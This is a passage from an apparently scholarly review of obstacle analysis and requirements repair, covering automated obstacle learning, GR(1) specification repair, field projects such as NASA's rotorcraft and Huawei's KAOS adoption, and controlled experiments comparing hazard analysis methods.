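and there are two domain properties: a train stops only if its driver is responsive, and only if the signal is visible. In the first counterexample, the signal changes to stop and the driver ignores it. In the witness, the signal changes to stop and the train stops. The learner's version of the goal is a default rule, which is that the train stops at a stop signal unless something obstructs it. In the counterexample the train carries on, so the learner needs a rule about what obstructs it, and it proposes

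◇(StopSignal ∧ ○¬DriverResponsive)

The engineer accepts this, and its negation rules out unresponsive drivers at stop signals. The next counterexample has a responsive driver, but something such as fog hides the signal:

◇(StopSignal ∧ ○¬SignalVisible)

On the third pass, Alrajeh and colleagues report, the model checker found no more violations, which is why they called the pair domain-complete.

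That result does not follow from the two listed properties. Both describe what a train needs to stop, but neither guarantees that a train with a responsive driver and a visible signal will stop. Ruling out a train that fails to stop under those conditions requires another property, like D4 in the runway example, but the published example does not include one. A trace of such a train might have reminded an engineer of the missing brakes.

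### The ambulance comparison

On the London ambulance model, the tool found all the obstacles that van Lamsweerde and Letier had derived by hand, as well as others. For the goal that a mobilised ambulance reaches the incident within 11 minutes, it proposed three obstacles: the ambulance goes out of service, somebody retracts the mobilisation, or somebody deallocates the ambulance. Only the first two match hand-derived obstacles. Alrajeh and colleagues connect the third to the incorrect allocations of 1992. Some traces were also useful in themselves. In one, an incident was resolved before any ambulance had set out, which showed that a domain property about resolved incidents was too weak.

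However, some of the new obstacles don't fit the definition of an obstacle. The deallocation formula covers any mobilised ambulance deallocated within 11 minutes. An ambulance that arrives after four minutes, treats the patient and is free again after nine fits the formula, but it has met the goal. Another result is named *CriticalCareNotGivenToPatient*, but its formula describes an injured patient who never critically needs some resource, which wouldn't prevent an incident from being resolved. The formula seems to come from an accidental difference between the two traces, since only the patient in the witness needs a resource. Alrajeh and colleagues have a theorem that every learned condition is an obstacle, but engineers would still be wise to check each one. They also acknowledge that some results were too general, such as an unresponsive driver when the signal is not at stop, and that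 supplying more witnesses helped.

One of the learned obstacles, that an ambulance intervenes and the incident is never resolved, is just the negated goal. Any set that includes the negated goal is domain-complete, so a claim of completeness means little until someone checks what the set contains.

Alrajeh and colleagues did not publish run times, the number of obstacles or the hours they spent, so the effort saved over manual work is unknown. They describe their case studies as medium-sized and the technique as scalable. The time to translate a formula for either program grows exponentially with the formula's length, which they consider acceptable because each goal or domain property is short. In a later overview, they report that size caused no problems and cite as a reference point a model of a nuclear plant's safety system with 29 basic yes-or-no facts.

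The encoding also takes work. Every fact needs a list of the events that make it true or false. The ambulance model allows several events between two ticks of a clock, but a transition system handles events one at a time, so Alrajeh and colleagues had to translate the model and add an artificial "tick" event. Algorithms could do much of this work only because a formal model already existed.

The domain properties matter more than any of this. The tool had the property that an ambulance must stay mobilised until it arrives, so it could find that somebody had retracted a mobilisation. Van Lamsweerde and Letier had used the same property in their own derivation. The comparison shows that software can take over manipulating formulas. People worked out what an ambulance needs, and the tool helped with that only by prompting them with traces.

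### Revising goals automatically

The same combination of programs can repair a specification. Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues (2013) used it in *Elaborating requirements using model checking and inductive learning* to learn requirements on a program's operations, with the engineer supplying the positive examples. *Automated Support for Diagnosis and Repair* gives a simple example in which a train's doors open while it is moving. The learner offers two repairs, allowing the doors to open only when the train has stopped or only when it is not accelerating. Both exclude the counterexample, but the second would let the doors open while the train travels at a steady 60 miles an hour. The engineer has to choose between them, although another round of model checking should also expose the bad repair.

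The overview's other example is a goal that assumes the nearest hospital can treat the patient. The tool found that the hospital might have no bed, and changed the goal so that patients go to a nearby hospital with the resources they need. Alrajeh and colleagues write that the original analysis had not identified this problem, but van Lamsweerde and Letier's list of obstacles includes a hospital with no free bed.

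Alrajeh, van Lamsweerde and colleagues (2016) automated two of the resolution tactics, goal weakening and goal substitution, in *Risk-Driven Revision of Requirements Models*. Their technique starts with obstacles that have already been identified. It collects traces in which an obstacle occurs and traces in which it does not, then searches for the smallest set of changes that makes every goal true in all of them. Constraints on the search keep parent goals and subgoals consistent, so a change to one goal spreads to the goals that depend on it.

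One example is an automatic handbrake. The goal is that the engine speeds up only if the driver presses the pedal, and the air conditioning obstructs this goal because it can also speed up the engine. One solution is to weaken the goal to allow for the air conditioning. The other uses a manual brake button that the engineers have added to the domain description. The learner replaces "pedal pressed" with "button off" in six goals, which counts as 12 changes (six deletions and six additions). The new model still depends on the engine speed, so a second pass replaces that with the state of an electronic brake controller. The tool found these substitutions only because somebody had already described the button and the controller.

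For the ambulance that breaks down on the way, the tool offered three weaker goals. They require the ambulance to arrive in time if:

- it is not broken down at the moment;
- it never breaks down;
- it does eventually arrive and does not break down before then.

Alrajeh and colleagues prefer the first, because no agent can realise the second and the third does not cover ambulances that never arrive. Yet the first helps only if the ambulance is already broken down when it is mobilised, as in their trace, where both events happen at the same time-point. If the ambulance sets off in working order and breaks down two minutes later, the condition was true at the start, so the goal still requires it to arrive and still fails.

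They prove only that a revised goal holds in the traces supplied and that refinements are complete with respect to those traces. Full correctness requires traces that represent everything that can happen in the domain. The procedure can be repeated with new traces, and a trace of a later breakdown would be an obvious choice.

Substitution worked better on the ambulance model. To handle cases where an order names one ambulance but another goes instead, the revised goal requires that some ambulance be mobilised for the incident. Seven other goals also had to change, with 18 deletions and additions in total. The revised goal resembles van Lamsweerde and Letier's proposal to let crews decide who leaves. Again, no run times are reported.

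In *Adapting Requirements Models to Varying Environments*, Alrajeh, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde later applied counterexample-guided learning to systems whose environment changes. The procedure keeps goals that do not depend on the environment fixed and favors the smallest changes to the rest of the model.

### Assumptions inferred from unrealisable specifications

A related line of research starts with a specification that no program can meet. It mostly uses GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic that divides a specification into assumptions about the environment and guarantees by the system. A specification is realisable if some controller can meet the guarantees in every environment that satisfies the assumptions. For GR(1), software can determine in reasonable time whether such a controller exists and build it if one exists.

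If no controller exists, the software can produce a *counterstrategy*, a way for the environment to defeat any controller. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) describes the usual remedy of repeatedly adding an assumption that rules out the counterstrategy and checking again until a controller exists. In *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement*, Cavezza and Alrajeh (2016) generate such assumptions without user input by working from the causes of the conflict. Their assumptions are weaker than those of the baseline methods, so they restrict the environment less.

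But these assumptions come from what the controller needs, and they may not hold in the real environment. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, warn that engineers may choose assumptions mainly to make a controller possible. The handbrake designers did something similar when they assumed that engine speed shows what the driver wants.

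In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) use the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. Adding the goal that high water always clears eventually made the specification unrealisable, because methane could stay in the mine for ever. They then added the assumption that, again and again, the mine is free of methane for two steps in a row. The realisability check revealed a missing assumption, since the goal depends on methane clearing, but it gives no reason to believe that methane will clear. In KAOS, the new assumption would need an agent responsible for it, perhaps a ventilation system, and would then get its own obstacle analysis.

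### Weakening assumptions after they fail

Other techniques apply after the environment has broken an assumption. In *Adapting specifications for reactive controllers*, Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues (2023) weaken the broken assumption until it permits what happened. If no controller can then keep all the guarantees, they weaken the guarantees too. The method produced a realisable specification in almost all of their benchmark cases.

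A realisable specification may still be a poor one. One benchmark is an arbiter that decides which of two components may use a shared connection on a chip. It must eventually serve every request but grant nothing while it is locked, and the original specification assumes it is never locked. Given a trace that violates this assumption, Buckworth and colleagues' method dropped both the assumption and the rule about locks, so the arbiter can now serve every request by ignoring the lock.

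Georgescu and colleagues search more widely. They collect many candidate specifications, discard those that give up more than necessary, and merge the rest. They compared the results with a simple baseline that deletes broken assumptions and then any guarantees that have become impossible to keep:

| Case study | Candidates examined | Baseline kept all guarantees | Learning kept all guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
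| Lift | 21 | yes | yes |
| Traffic Updated | 21 | yes | yes |
| Traffic Single | 12 | no | yes |
| Arbiter | 831 | no | yes |
| Minepump | 4,571 | no | yes |

Keeping every guarantee in all five cases is a good result, but the number of candidates is high for such small examples. Georgescu and colleagues recommend the method only where there is no hard time limit.

In the lift case and one of the traffic cases, both methods kept every guarantee. Georgescu and colleagues prefer the learned version because its assumptions are stronger and so closer to the original. They argue that overly weak assumptions can make later adaptations give up guarantees unnecessarily. Other researchers prefer the weakest assumptions, which seem safer for a system already in use because the same guarantees hold in more environments.

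Georgescu and colleagues discuss two alternative assumptions for the arbiter. One is that the arbiter is unlocked whenever it grants access. This is logically equivalent to the guarantee that it grants nothing while locked, so it turns a requirement on the arbiter into an assumption about its environment. It also does not prevent somebody from locking the arbiter forever, which would leave requests unanswered. The other is that the arbiter always becomes unlocked eventually. This would solve the problem if it were true, but the trace contains no evidence for it, and no finite trace could contradict it. A monitor for broken assumptions would therefore never raise an alarm, however long the lock lasted. Adding a deadline would at least make the assumption testable.

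The 2025 experiments used repair on a running system, a program that learns by trial and error, with a *shield* that blocks any action the specification forbids. When the environment broke an assumption, the system paused, repaired the specification and rebuilt the shield. In the simulated mine, methane and high water occurred together, which the designers had assumed would never happen. The repaired specification requires pumping only when there is no methane. The program satisfied this specification in every run with the adaptive shield, but never with any of the fixed shields.

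The second test was Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. Oxygen began to run out twice as fast as the designers had assumed. The adaptive shield kept the rule that the submarine must never run out of oxygen and weakened the obligation to reach some of the divers. It succeeded every time, as did a shield built in advance from the correct oxygen model. A fixed shield built from the wrong model always failed.

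Georgescu and colleagues define success as satisfying the repaired guarantees, so the perfect score in Seaquest ignores divers whom the submarine no longer has to reach. In the mine test, some weakening of the guarantees was unavoidable because a pump cannot be on and off at once. In both tests the repair is at least explicit, so a person can read which guarantee it weakened. The method requires an environment with a finite number of distinct states, and repairing large specifications can be slow.

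*INPROVF* (2025) applies language models to the same problem in robot controllers. The GR1MINE program in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) instead learns the whole specification from examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, producing separate assumptions and guarantees. It found a formula for each of the 60 benchmark specifications. An earlier program that did not separate assumptions from guarantees produced specifications that were either unrealisable or trivial.

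### Limits of models and of traces

A tool that learns from a model can find combinations of events that have never occurred. No accident had to happen before the ambulance tool could propose that an ambulance might go out of service on its way. But the tool can only combine facts that somebody has encoded, and its counterexamples may include events impossible in reality.

A trace from a real system is reliable evidence that something can happen, even if nobody had thought of it, but a failure has to happen before a trace can show it. The records of a bank that nobody has attacked contain no example of a thief trying one PIN on thousands of accounts. Traces also contain only what the system records. If a car logs the pedal and the engine speed but not the air conditioning, a learner can detect that the handbrake designers' assumption is false, but it cannot learn the exception that would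 correct it.

Most of the evidence so far comes from models, even where the method is meant for real traces. The 2026 study used benchmark specifications with a violation supplied for each, and the 2025 study used simulations. *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (2026) uses traces from Simulink, a simulation tool. A simulated trace can include behavior that the engineer who wrote the specification did not expect, but it cannot include anything the simulator leaves out. The same limit applies to simulated failures of machine-learning components.

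However, real traces can supply terms that a model lacks. After the Warsaw accident, analysts could add "one landing gear is off the ground" to the domain description of the runway example. A model checker could then search for combinations that did not happen that day, such as a landing with one gear in the air and the wheels on the other aquaplaning.

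## What projects and controlled studies show about missed conditions

Models and simulations can show that a technique works as designed. To learn whether it helps people on real projects and how much they still overlook, researchers need field reports and experiments in which several people analyse the same system.

### The NASA rotorcraft

NASA's Autonomous Rotorcraft Project turned two small crop-dusting helicopters into unpiloted research aircraft. In *Using obstacle analysis to identify contingency requirements on an unpiloted aerial vehicle*, Lutz, Patterson-Hine and colleagues (2006) describe applying a simplified form of KAOS to the project. The aircraft were already flying, but engineers kept transferring tasks from people to software, and each transfer created new ways to fail. At first, for example, a pilot on the ground steered the aircraft around simulated buildings. Later the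 software followed a path calculated before take-off, and later still it allowed for objects that appeared during the flight.

The project asked for an analysis of two subsystems, the radio link and the cameras. The radio link matters because many unpiloted aircraft end the flight when they lose it, sometimes with a hard landing. The cameras help the aircraft land and can supply position data when other components fail.

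Lutz and colleagues worked informally and by hand. They drew goal graphs only where the developers were confused or disagreed, and otherwise relied on existing diagrams and weekly team meetings. They found obstacles mainly with two established safety techniques:

- *Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts from a component or an input and asks what follows if it goes wrong. The analysts considered what would happen if each input were missing, corrupt or badly timed, and if the software hung in each of its states. The table for one goal had 21 failure modes and the table for another had 29. In one failure mode, an image carries the wrong position data and misleads the software into a wrong control decision.
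- Fault trees work backwards from a failure, and here the failures were negated goals. Stereo imaging, for example, needs a left and a right image. There are two cameras on the left, so the left image fails only if both cameras do, and each can fail because its picture is too dark or too bright.

The fault trees also revealed causes outside the machinery, such as a strong crosswind or a lens cap left on, which had happened on other unpiloted aircraft.

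The analysts got their most useful results when they worked out how to respond to these obstacles. For example, one possible response to images exceeding the available memory was to keep only those most likely to show the target, judging by the aircraft's location and the camera's direction. But the camera software had no access to the GPS data, so this goal was not realisable in Letier and van Lamsweerde's sense. Most of the new software requirements dealt with gaps in what the software could monitor or control.

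Lutz and colleagues added a third condition, availability, because some components were not yet installed. When other wireless devices interfered with the radio link, the best response was to switch to another medium. The equipment for that did not exist yet, so a human pilot had to take over.

KAOS gave the analysts little guidance on two problems. The first was isolating a failure. If the aircraft stops sending data, people on the ground notice immediately but may not know which part has failed. The second was interactions between features, for which the analysts borrowed guidelines from research on product lines.

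The analysts on the rotorcraft project did not log their hours, so they could only rank their tasks by effort. In the typical project that van Lamsweerde describes, modelling takes the most time, at 33%, while validating the model and negotiating alternatives takes 9%. On the rotorcraft project, validation and negotiation took the most effort and modelling came second, largely because the analysts could reuse the tables and fault trees.

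### Usefulness without a measure of completeness

The rotorcraft study is good evidence that obstacle analysis can help a working project find requirements it has missed, but it gives little evidence of how many the project still missed. Lutz and colleagues do not claim completeness, since they had no full goal graph from which to prove it. They do not report how many new requirements they derived or which failures occurred in later flights.

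They did verify some of the results. A diagnostic tool showed that the system, as modelled at one point, could not distinguish a dirty lens from a fault in the range calculation. They then simulated several obstacles on the ground, for instance by covering a lens. The simulations revealed no further problems with the requirements, but they included only obstacles already on the list.

It is also hard to say what obstacle analysis contributed. Most of the obstacles came from the failure-mode tables and fault trees, which a team could have used without KAOS. KAOS itself seems to have contributed the realisability conditions and the tactics for resolving obstacles. Agent substitution applied most often, because on-board software can react when ground control is too slow. To isolate the effect of KAOS, a second team would have to analyse the same aircraft with the tables and trees alone.

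### Other field projects

*Runtime Fault Detection in Programmed Molecular Systems* (2017) reports similar benefits for a molecular device that has to detect when another molecular system's regular "heartbeat" stops. The analysts looked for situations in which the subgoals hold but their parent goal fails. They found that the subgoals were insufficient without a further domain property (an incomplete refinement, in KAOS terms), because detection depends on a chemical interaction between the heartbeat molecules and the detector. The designers therefore added a grace period before detection has to work.

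In *Reusing empirical knowledge during cloud computing adoption* (2020), the software architect selects likely obstacles from a repository of past experience and refines them for the new system. For example, "cloud outage" becomes a disrupted local network or a data centre without power. This saves work compared with deriving obstacles from scratch, but the starting list contains only problems that somebody has already recorded.

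Two British projects used i* models instead of KAOS. In *Exploring the Impact of Software Requirements on System-Wide Goals* (2012), Lockerbie, Maiden and colleagues added *satisfaction arguments* to these models. Each argument names a goal, the means of reaching it and the domain properties the link depends on, and explains why the means should work. It is an informal version of Jackson's entailment.

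The first project was at NATS, the UK's air navigation service, which planned a tool to warn controllers when an unknown aircraft enters controlled airspace. The model had 25 actors, and the analysts wrote eight arguments with 22 domain properties. One argument depends on the controller watching the radar picture and on alerts appearing only there. The original model had left out these properties, which the analysts considered important. They then began marking which of 138 tasks and resources each of 31 requirements would help or hinder, but the study ended before they finished, so they never assessed the effects on safety goals.

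An analyst at the Health Protection Agency spent about five days applying the whole method to the UK's system for monitoring HIV/AIDS patients. He recorded 40 domain properties, 13 of which he noticed only when he checked requested changes against the model. Of 29 requests, three would have harmed the system's goals and three revealed redundant tasks or resources. The agency revised all six before implementing them. This is a concrete benefit, but the analyst had five years' experience with the system and is a co-author of the paper. Nobody tested whether he would have noticed the same problems by simply reading the requests.

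Some of the conflicts disappeared less convincingly, because the analyst rewrote the arguments for the affected goals so that none of those goals failed. In one case, a request would have let the system create death reports from several sources, although different formats could make the cause of death harder to check. Lockerbie and colleagues write that adding domain assumptions could rescue potentially failing goals. Unless somebody checks that the new assumptions are true, this has the same problem as careless goal weakening.

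Alrajeh, Russo and colleagues tried to automate part of this work with engineers from Rolls-Royce in *Computational Alignment of Goals and Scenarios for Complex Systems* (2013). Their example is the control system for an aircraft engine's adjustable vanes, which change the angle at which air meets the rotor blades. The goal is to keep the vanes' motor running. One program generates what-if questions from lists of abnormal events, such as what happens if the speed signal from one of the engine's shafts is missing. When the researchers removed this signal from a logical model, a second program reported that the goal was no longer achievable. The model had two control channels, but both needed the signal, so losing it disabled them both.

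A learning program then proposed that, without the signal, each channel should calculate its demand from the remaining inputs, such as the speed of another shaft and the altitude. It proposed this because the user had specified that the calculation should still succeed in this scenario. An engineer would have to judge whether the remaining inputs are accurate enough. Rolls-Royce's involvement makes the example realistic, but the work was an early prototype applied to a modified version of the system. The researchers did not count how many real failures it could anticipate.

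### Controlled comparisons of related methods

No known controlled experiment compares how many accidental failures people find with goal models and how many they find with scenarios, checklists, fault trees or HAZOP. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other methods.

Jurkiewicz, Nawrocki and colleagues (2015), in *HAZOP-based identification of events in use cases*, tested whether HAZOP guidewords help reviewers find exceptions. They removed all the exceptions from a specification with 33 use cases, which are step-by-step descriptions of how somebody uses a system. Participants had an hour to work out what could interrupt each step. Half worked in any way they liked, and the others combined guidewords such as "no", "more" and "late" with three topics: input and output data, stored data, and time. The first experiment had 18 students, and the second had 82 professionals, 64 of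 whom produced usable results.

| Participants | Method | Steps reviewed per minute | Share of known exceptions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 students | Their own | 2.23 | 17% |
| 9 students | Guidewords | 0.64 | 26% |
| 32 professionals | Their own | 1.77 | 15% |
| 32 professionals | Guidewords | 1.04 | 19% |

In both experiments, the guidewords significantly increased the share of exceptions found. However, that share covers only the steps each participant reached. The students without guidewords reviewed more than three times as many steps, so they probably found more exceptions in total during the hour. Guidewords therefore seem better suited to a critical part of a system than to a quick review of the whole.

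The low shares suggest that one person working alone misses most of what a large group would find. The "known exceptions" are only those that participants in the two experiments proposed and the researchers accepted. An exception that nobody thought of does not count as missed, so the true shares could be lower.

The researchers also rejected 1,593 of the 4,024 proposals as invalid or impossible for the software to detect, and later excluded internal failures, connection problems and timeouts. These exclusions make sense for use cases, but they remove many of the conditions that matter in obstacle analysis. They would probably rule out, for example, an ambulance crew silently taking another crew's order.

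*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA. In STPA, or systems-theoretic process analysis, analysts model a system as control loops and examine how each control action could become unsafe, even if no component fails. Twenty-one students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used all three techniques, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or aircraft collision avoidance.

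| Technique | "Recall" | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 30% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 0.443 | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA produced the most safety requirements and the widest variety, but took longest. "Recall" is a misleading name for the first measure. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided the number of requirements from each technique by the total from all three. The three figures add up to exactly 1, but they would exceed 1 if two techniques had found the same requirement and the total had counted it only once. They therefore seem to measure each technique's share of the requirements the students wrote down, which does not reflect requirements that all the groups missed. Each technique's results also come from only three group reports.

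Two methods produced similar numbers of risks but rather different lists when staff applied them to a clinic service for patients on blood-thinning drugs. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) reports on two workshops held on the same day, each with five staff. (This is Henry Potts, not the Colin Potts who introduced obstacles.) One group spent two hours on a structured brainstorming method called SWIFT and named 61 risks. The other spent six hours, including lunch, on a healthcare version of FMEA and named 72. Less than half of each list had a match in the other, even though both groups had the same facilitators and the same diagram of the work. The workshops' findings also overlapped little with risks the service had already identified through incident investigations, staff interviews and board meetings.

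### Comparing predictions with real incidents

Two hospital studies come closer to measuring recall because they compare FMEA results with reported incidents. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012), Shebl, Franklin and Barber examined two teams' analyses of the use of two antibiotics. The hospitals' database contained 22 relevant incidents, and the teams had named the type of failure in 13 of them (59%). Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that an FMEA at a UK radiotherapy centre had failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents.

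These shares are much higher than those in the guideword experiments, but the two are not comparable. The hospital lists contain incidents that people noticed and reported, while the experimental lists include anything that a participant thought of and the researchers accepted. The antibiotic incidents happened between January 2006 and January 2009, before the teams met in 2009. The hospitals therefore already had reports of omitted doses, which makes it particularly striking that the teams did not identify this problem.

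No known study measures the recall of obstacle analysis against an independent list of later failures. The retrospective ambulance analysis used a list of real failures, but the analysts had read it before they began. Recall would be difficult to measure even if analysts sealed their predictions in advance.

It is hard to decide what counts as one condition. In *Experience with STPA* (2018), four hazards from a HAZOP study correspond to nine unsafe control actions from STPA, so a method can appear to find more than twice as much by dividing the same problem more finely. Potts and colleagues had to add a category for partial matches, such as the one between "unaware of patient transport needs" and a failure to identify a patient's special requirements.

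The total number of risks is also unknown. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. If the two clinic workshops had 30 risks in common, the same calculation gives 61 × 72 ÷ 30, or about 146 risks, of which the workshops together found 103. A smaller overlap would imply a larger total. This estimate is rough because it assumes that all risks are equally easy to find. Obvious risks tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low, and the calculation leaves out risks that neither group could have imagined.

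Successful prevention can also make a useful analysis appear to have poor recall. If analysts predict an obstacle and the designers eliminate it, it never appears among the later failures. Those failures are therefore disproportionately conditions that the analysts missed or the designers ignored. Researchers could avoid this by withholding the predictions from the designers, but that would be hard to justify for an aircraft or a hospital.

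Reports of near misses can recover some of this evidence. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a pilot scheme in which staff reported incidents and near misses, and a safety officer checked the reports against an existing database of failure modes. Such a report can show that the analysts had anticipated an error that a safeguard stopped, but an error that the design makes impossible never generates a report.

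## Industrial adoption and why it stayed limited

Researchers took part in most of the projects in the previous section. Surveys and literature counts give some idea of how often companies use goal models without researchers' help. These figures are weak evidence of merit, since a method's popularity may not reflect its usefulness. They also cover all uses of goal models, not just obstacle analysis.

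### Who writes about goal models

*Goal-oriented requirements engineering: an extended systematic mapping study* (Horkoff, Aydemir and colleagues, 2019) classified the most-cited papers on the subject. Horkoff and colleagues searched Scopus in December 2015 and found 966 papers. They examined the 350 with at least three citations and discarded 104 as off-topic, which left 246.

| What the paper contains | Share of the 246 papers |
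|---|---|
| A new proposal | 91% |
| Any evaluation | 63% |
| A case study | 53% |
| A tool or other implementation | 49% |
| A formalisation | 40% |
| A test of scalability | 27% |
| A controlled experiment | 7% |

A paper can appear in several rows. It could fairly easily count as a case study, because the data could come from somebody else's earlier case. A paper that tried a new technique on the 1992 ambulance inquiry would probably have qualified.

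KAOS and i* each accounted for about 13% of the papers, and 52 other frameworks appeared in only one paper each. Papers with formalisations received more than their share of citations, and those with case studies slightly less. This gives researchers who want to be cited more reason to invent a method than to test an existing one.

Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues (2017), in *Does Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering Achieve Its Goal?*, examined an earlier version of the same collection for practitioner involvement. In 86% of the papers, no author came from industry or an applied research institute. They counted 120 papers with case studies, and 83% of these studies took place in artificial conditions. About three quarters of the 120 tested whether a new approach was feasible, and the rest assessed how useful existing ones were. Most did not ask practitioners for feedback. Based on this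 evidence, Chuniversiteit, a website that summarises software research, describes the field as mostly "by academia, for academia".

That is a fair description of the papers, but it does not show how much companies use the methods, because a company that uses one has little reason to write a paper about it. Delima, Wardoyo and Mustofa (2021) reviewed 126 papers published from 2016 onwards and call the approach widely used, but the number of papers only shows that researchers are still interested, not that companies use it.

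### What practitioners report

*Status Quo in Requirements Engineering* (Wagner, Méndez Fernández and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 228 organisations in ten countries in Europe and the Americas, conducted in 2014 and 2015 with one invited respondent per organisation. Respondents ticked the ways they documented functional requirements. "Semi-formal" meant diagrams such as those of UML, the standard notation for software design, and "formal" meant a notation with a mathematical basis.

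| Type of document | Free text | Text with constraints | Semi-formal | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements lists | 42% | 35% | 8% | 12% |
| Use cases | 31% | 30% | 39% | 10% |
| Business process models | 38% | 20% | 23% | 15% |
| Data models | 16% | 14% | 33% | 18% |
| Goal models | 26% | 14% | 6% | 5% |

Wagner and colleagues had predicted that semi-formal and formal goal models would both be in common use, but they had to drop both predictions. Even the 5% figure for formal goal models may be too high. It is hard to believe that 18% of organisations keep data models with a mathematical basis, so some respondents probably understood "formal" more loosely.

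More than a third of companies drew use cases and a third drew data models, so they evidently don't object to diagrams in general. The 26% who documented goals in free text are harder to interpret, because such a document could be a careful refinement in words or a paragraph of aims at the front of a specification. The figures are more than ten years old, and practice may have changed since, especially now that language models can draft such documents.

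Mavin and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 46 practitioners from their own professional networks. These practitioners had probably heard more about goal models than most, so their answers are likely biased in the method's favor. Many respondents thought in terms of goals and requirements, but they agreed little on what a goal is or how to use one. Wagner and colleagues quote the study as finding that the use of goals is "inconsistent, informal, and rarely utilises formal modelling approaches". Respondents who had tried formal approaches appreciated the benefits but worried about the overhead and whether the approaches would scale. Those who hadn't tried them often mentioned barriers to adoption or said they had no need for them.

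### Twenty projects with consultants

KAOS has done better in industry than the surveys might suggest, at least when experts do the modelling. Van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering: A Roundtrip from Research to Practice* describes about 20 industrial projects in which consultants at CEDITI, a spin-off of his university, had used KAOS by 2004. The projects included systems for a hospital emergency service, a newspaper's back office and supermarket discounts.

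A medium-sized project took one or two consultants between two and five months, for a total of 3 to 8 person-months. The typical division of the work was:

- interviews: 16%
- writing up the interviews and gathering information from other sources: 27%
- modelling goals, objects, agents and operations: 33%
- validation, negotiation, revision and documentation: 9%
- everything else: 15%

Any careful requirements project needs interviews and notes, so the extra effort KAOS requires is probably closer to the time spent on modelling alone, between one and about two and a half person-months. The client received a requirements document of 100 to 300 pages and a model, which contained 56 to 640 goals in the seven projects with published figures.

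Most of these projects involved no formal analysis, but the consultants used the formal refinement patterns as an informal guide. Van Lamsweerde found that this helped them notice missing goals and overlooked alternatives. He also reports that asking what could go wrong exposed missing requirements in many projects that were not mission-critical. Managers studied the goal diagrams closely, especially where they showed alternatives or responsibilities, but cared little for UML object models.

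Van Lamsweerde reports that in most projects the customers agreed the document was incomparably better than anything they had seen before. But they had no other document about the same system to compare it with, and van Lamsweerde invented the method he was reporting on. He does not say whether any client went on to build goal models after the consultants left.

### Three years at Huawei

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, set out to have its own staff use the method. *Improving Requirements Engineering through Goal-oriented Models and Tools*, by Ponsard and Darimont, describes the attempt up to the end of 2016. Darimont works for Respect-IT, which makes Objectiver, the KAOS tool Huawei chose, so he had an interest in its success.

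Huawei made contact with the research community at a conference in 2013. Over the following year it ran training sessions at research sites across China, and the users it trained tried the method and the tool. They soon found that full KAOS, with its four connected models of goals, objects, agents and operations, was too much. Huawei kept the goals and the responsibilities. It dropped the object model because its engineers already had their own way of describing the domain, and the operation model because they specified behaviour later through worked examples. It also added its own categories of requirement.

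The developers spent most of the next two years working on the software. They connected the tool to Microsoft Word so that an analyst could mark a goal in a document and have it appear in the model. They also added Chinese menus, a way to compare versions and links to the company's testing platform. Eventually they replaced the desktop program with a web-based one because the desktop version could not support enough people working together.

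At the end of this, the tool had fewer than 30 active users at Huawei, a company with more than 170,000 employees, over 45% of them in research and development. Huawei had applied the approach to a few pilots, and Ponsard and Darimont write that it was too early to quantify any gain in quality or productivity. They expected the wider introduction during 2017. Huawei thought the method worth three years of investment, more than most methods from the literature have attracted, but the case does not yet show that the investment paid off or that goal models became routine there.

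### Engineers learning GRL

Perhaps engineers find goal models difficult. *Teaching Goal Modeling to Engineering Professionals* (Daun, Keller and Brings, 2017) offers evidence on this from a GRL course at a German-based manufacturer of safety-critical embedded systems with more than 85,000 employees. The participating engineers had no training in software engineering or modelling. They studied videos and exercises and applied what they learned to one of the company's products, with a conference call every two weeks and a full-day workshop every month.

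The engineers grasped goal modelling much faster than the other kinds of modelling in the course, and their first draft was technically good, but its hierarchy was rather flat. They knew which goals belonged together and placed them side by side on the page, but they did not introduce subgoals to show the connection. This is a serious omission for obstacle analysis because it leaves no refinement to test.

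Engelsman and Wieringa first found that practising enterprise architects had trouble with the concepts of ARMOR, a graphical language for business goals. They then repeated the exercise with requirements engineering experts in *Understandability of Goal Concepts by Requirements Engineering Experts* (2014). The experts made fewer mistakes, but of similar types. More training would therefore probably reduce the errors without removing them, and the language itself may be partly at fault.

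The two results are compatible. Daun and colleagues observed engineers who had regular help from their teachers. Most people find it easy to say what they want a system to do, but harder to decide whether a statement is a goal, a requirement or an assumption.

### Which explanations fit

Temporal logic explains little of the limited uptake of KAOS, though it is the most obvious thing to blame. Most of the CEDITI projects did not use it, and only 6% of the organisations that Wagner and colleagues surveyed drew semi-formal goal models, which require no formal logic.

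Poor tools are a more plausible explanation for the limited adoption, though a company seems to need some other reason to adopt the method even when it has good tools. Van Lamsweerde writes that the CEDITI projects could not have succeeded without a professional version of the research software, and the engineers whom Daun and colleagues taught wanted goal modelling supported in the development tool they already had. But Huawei got a tool adapted to its wishes over several years and still had at most a few dozen users.

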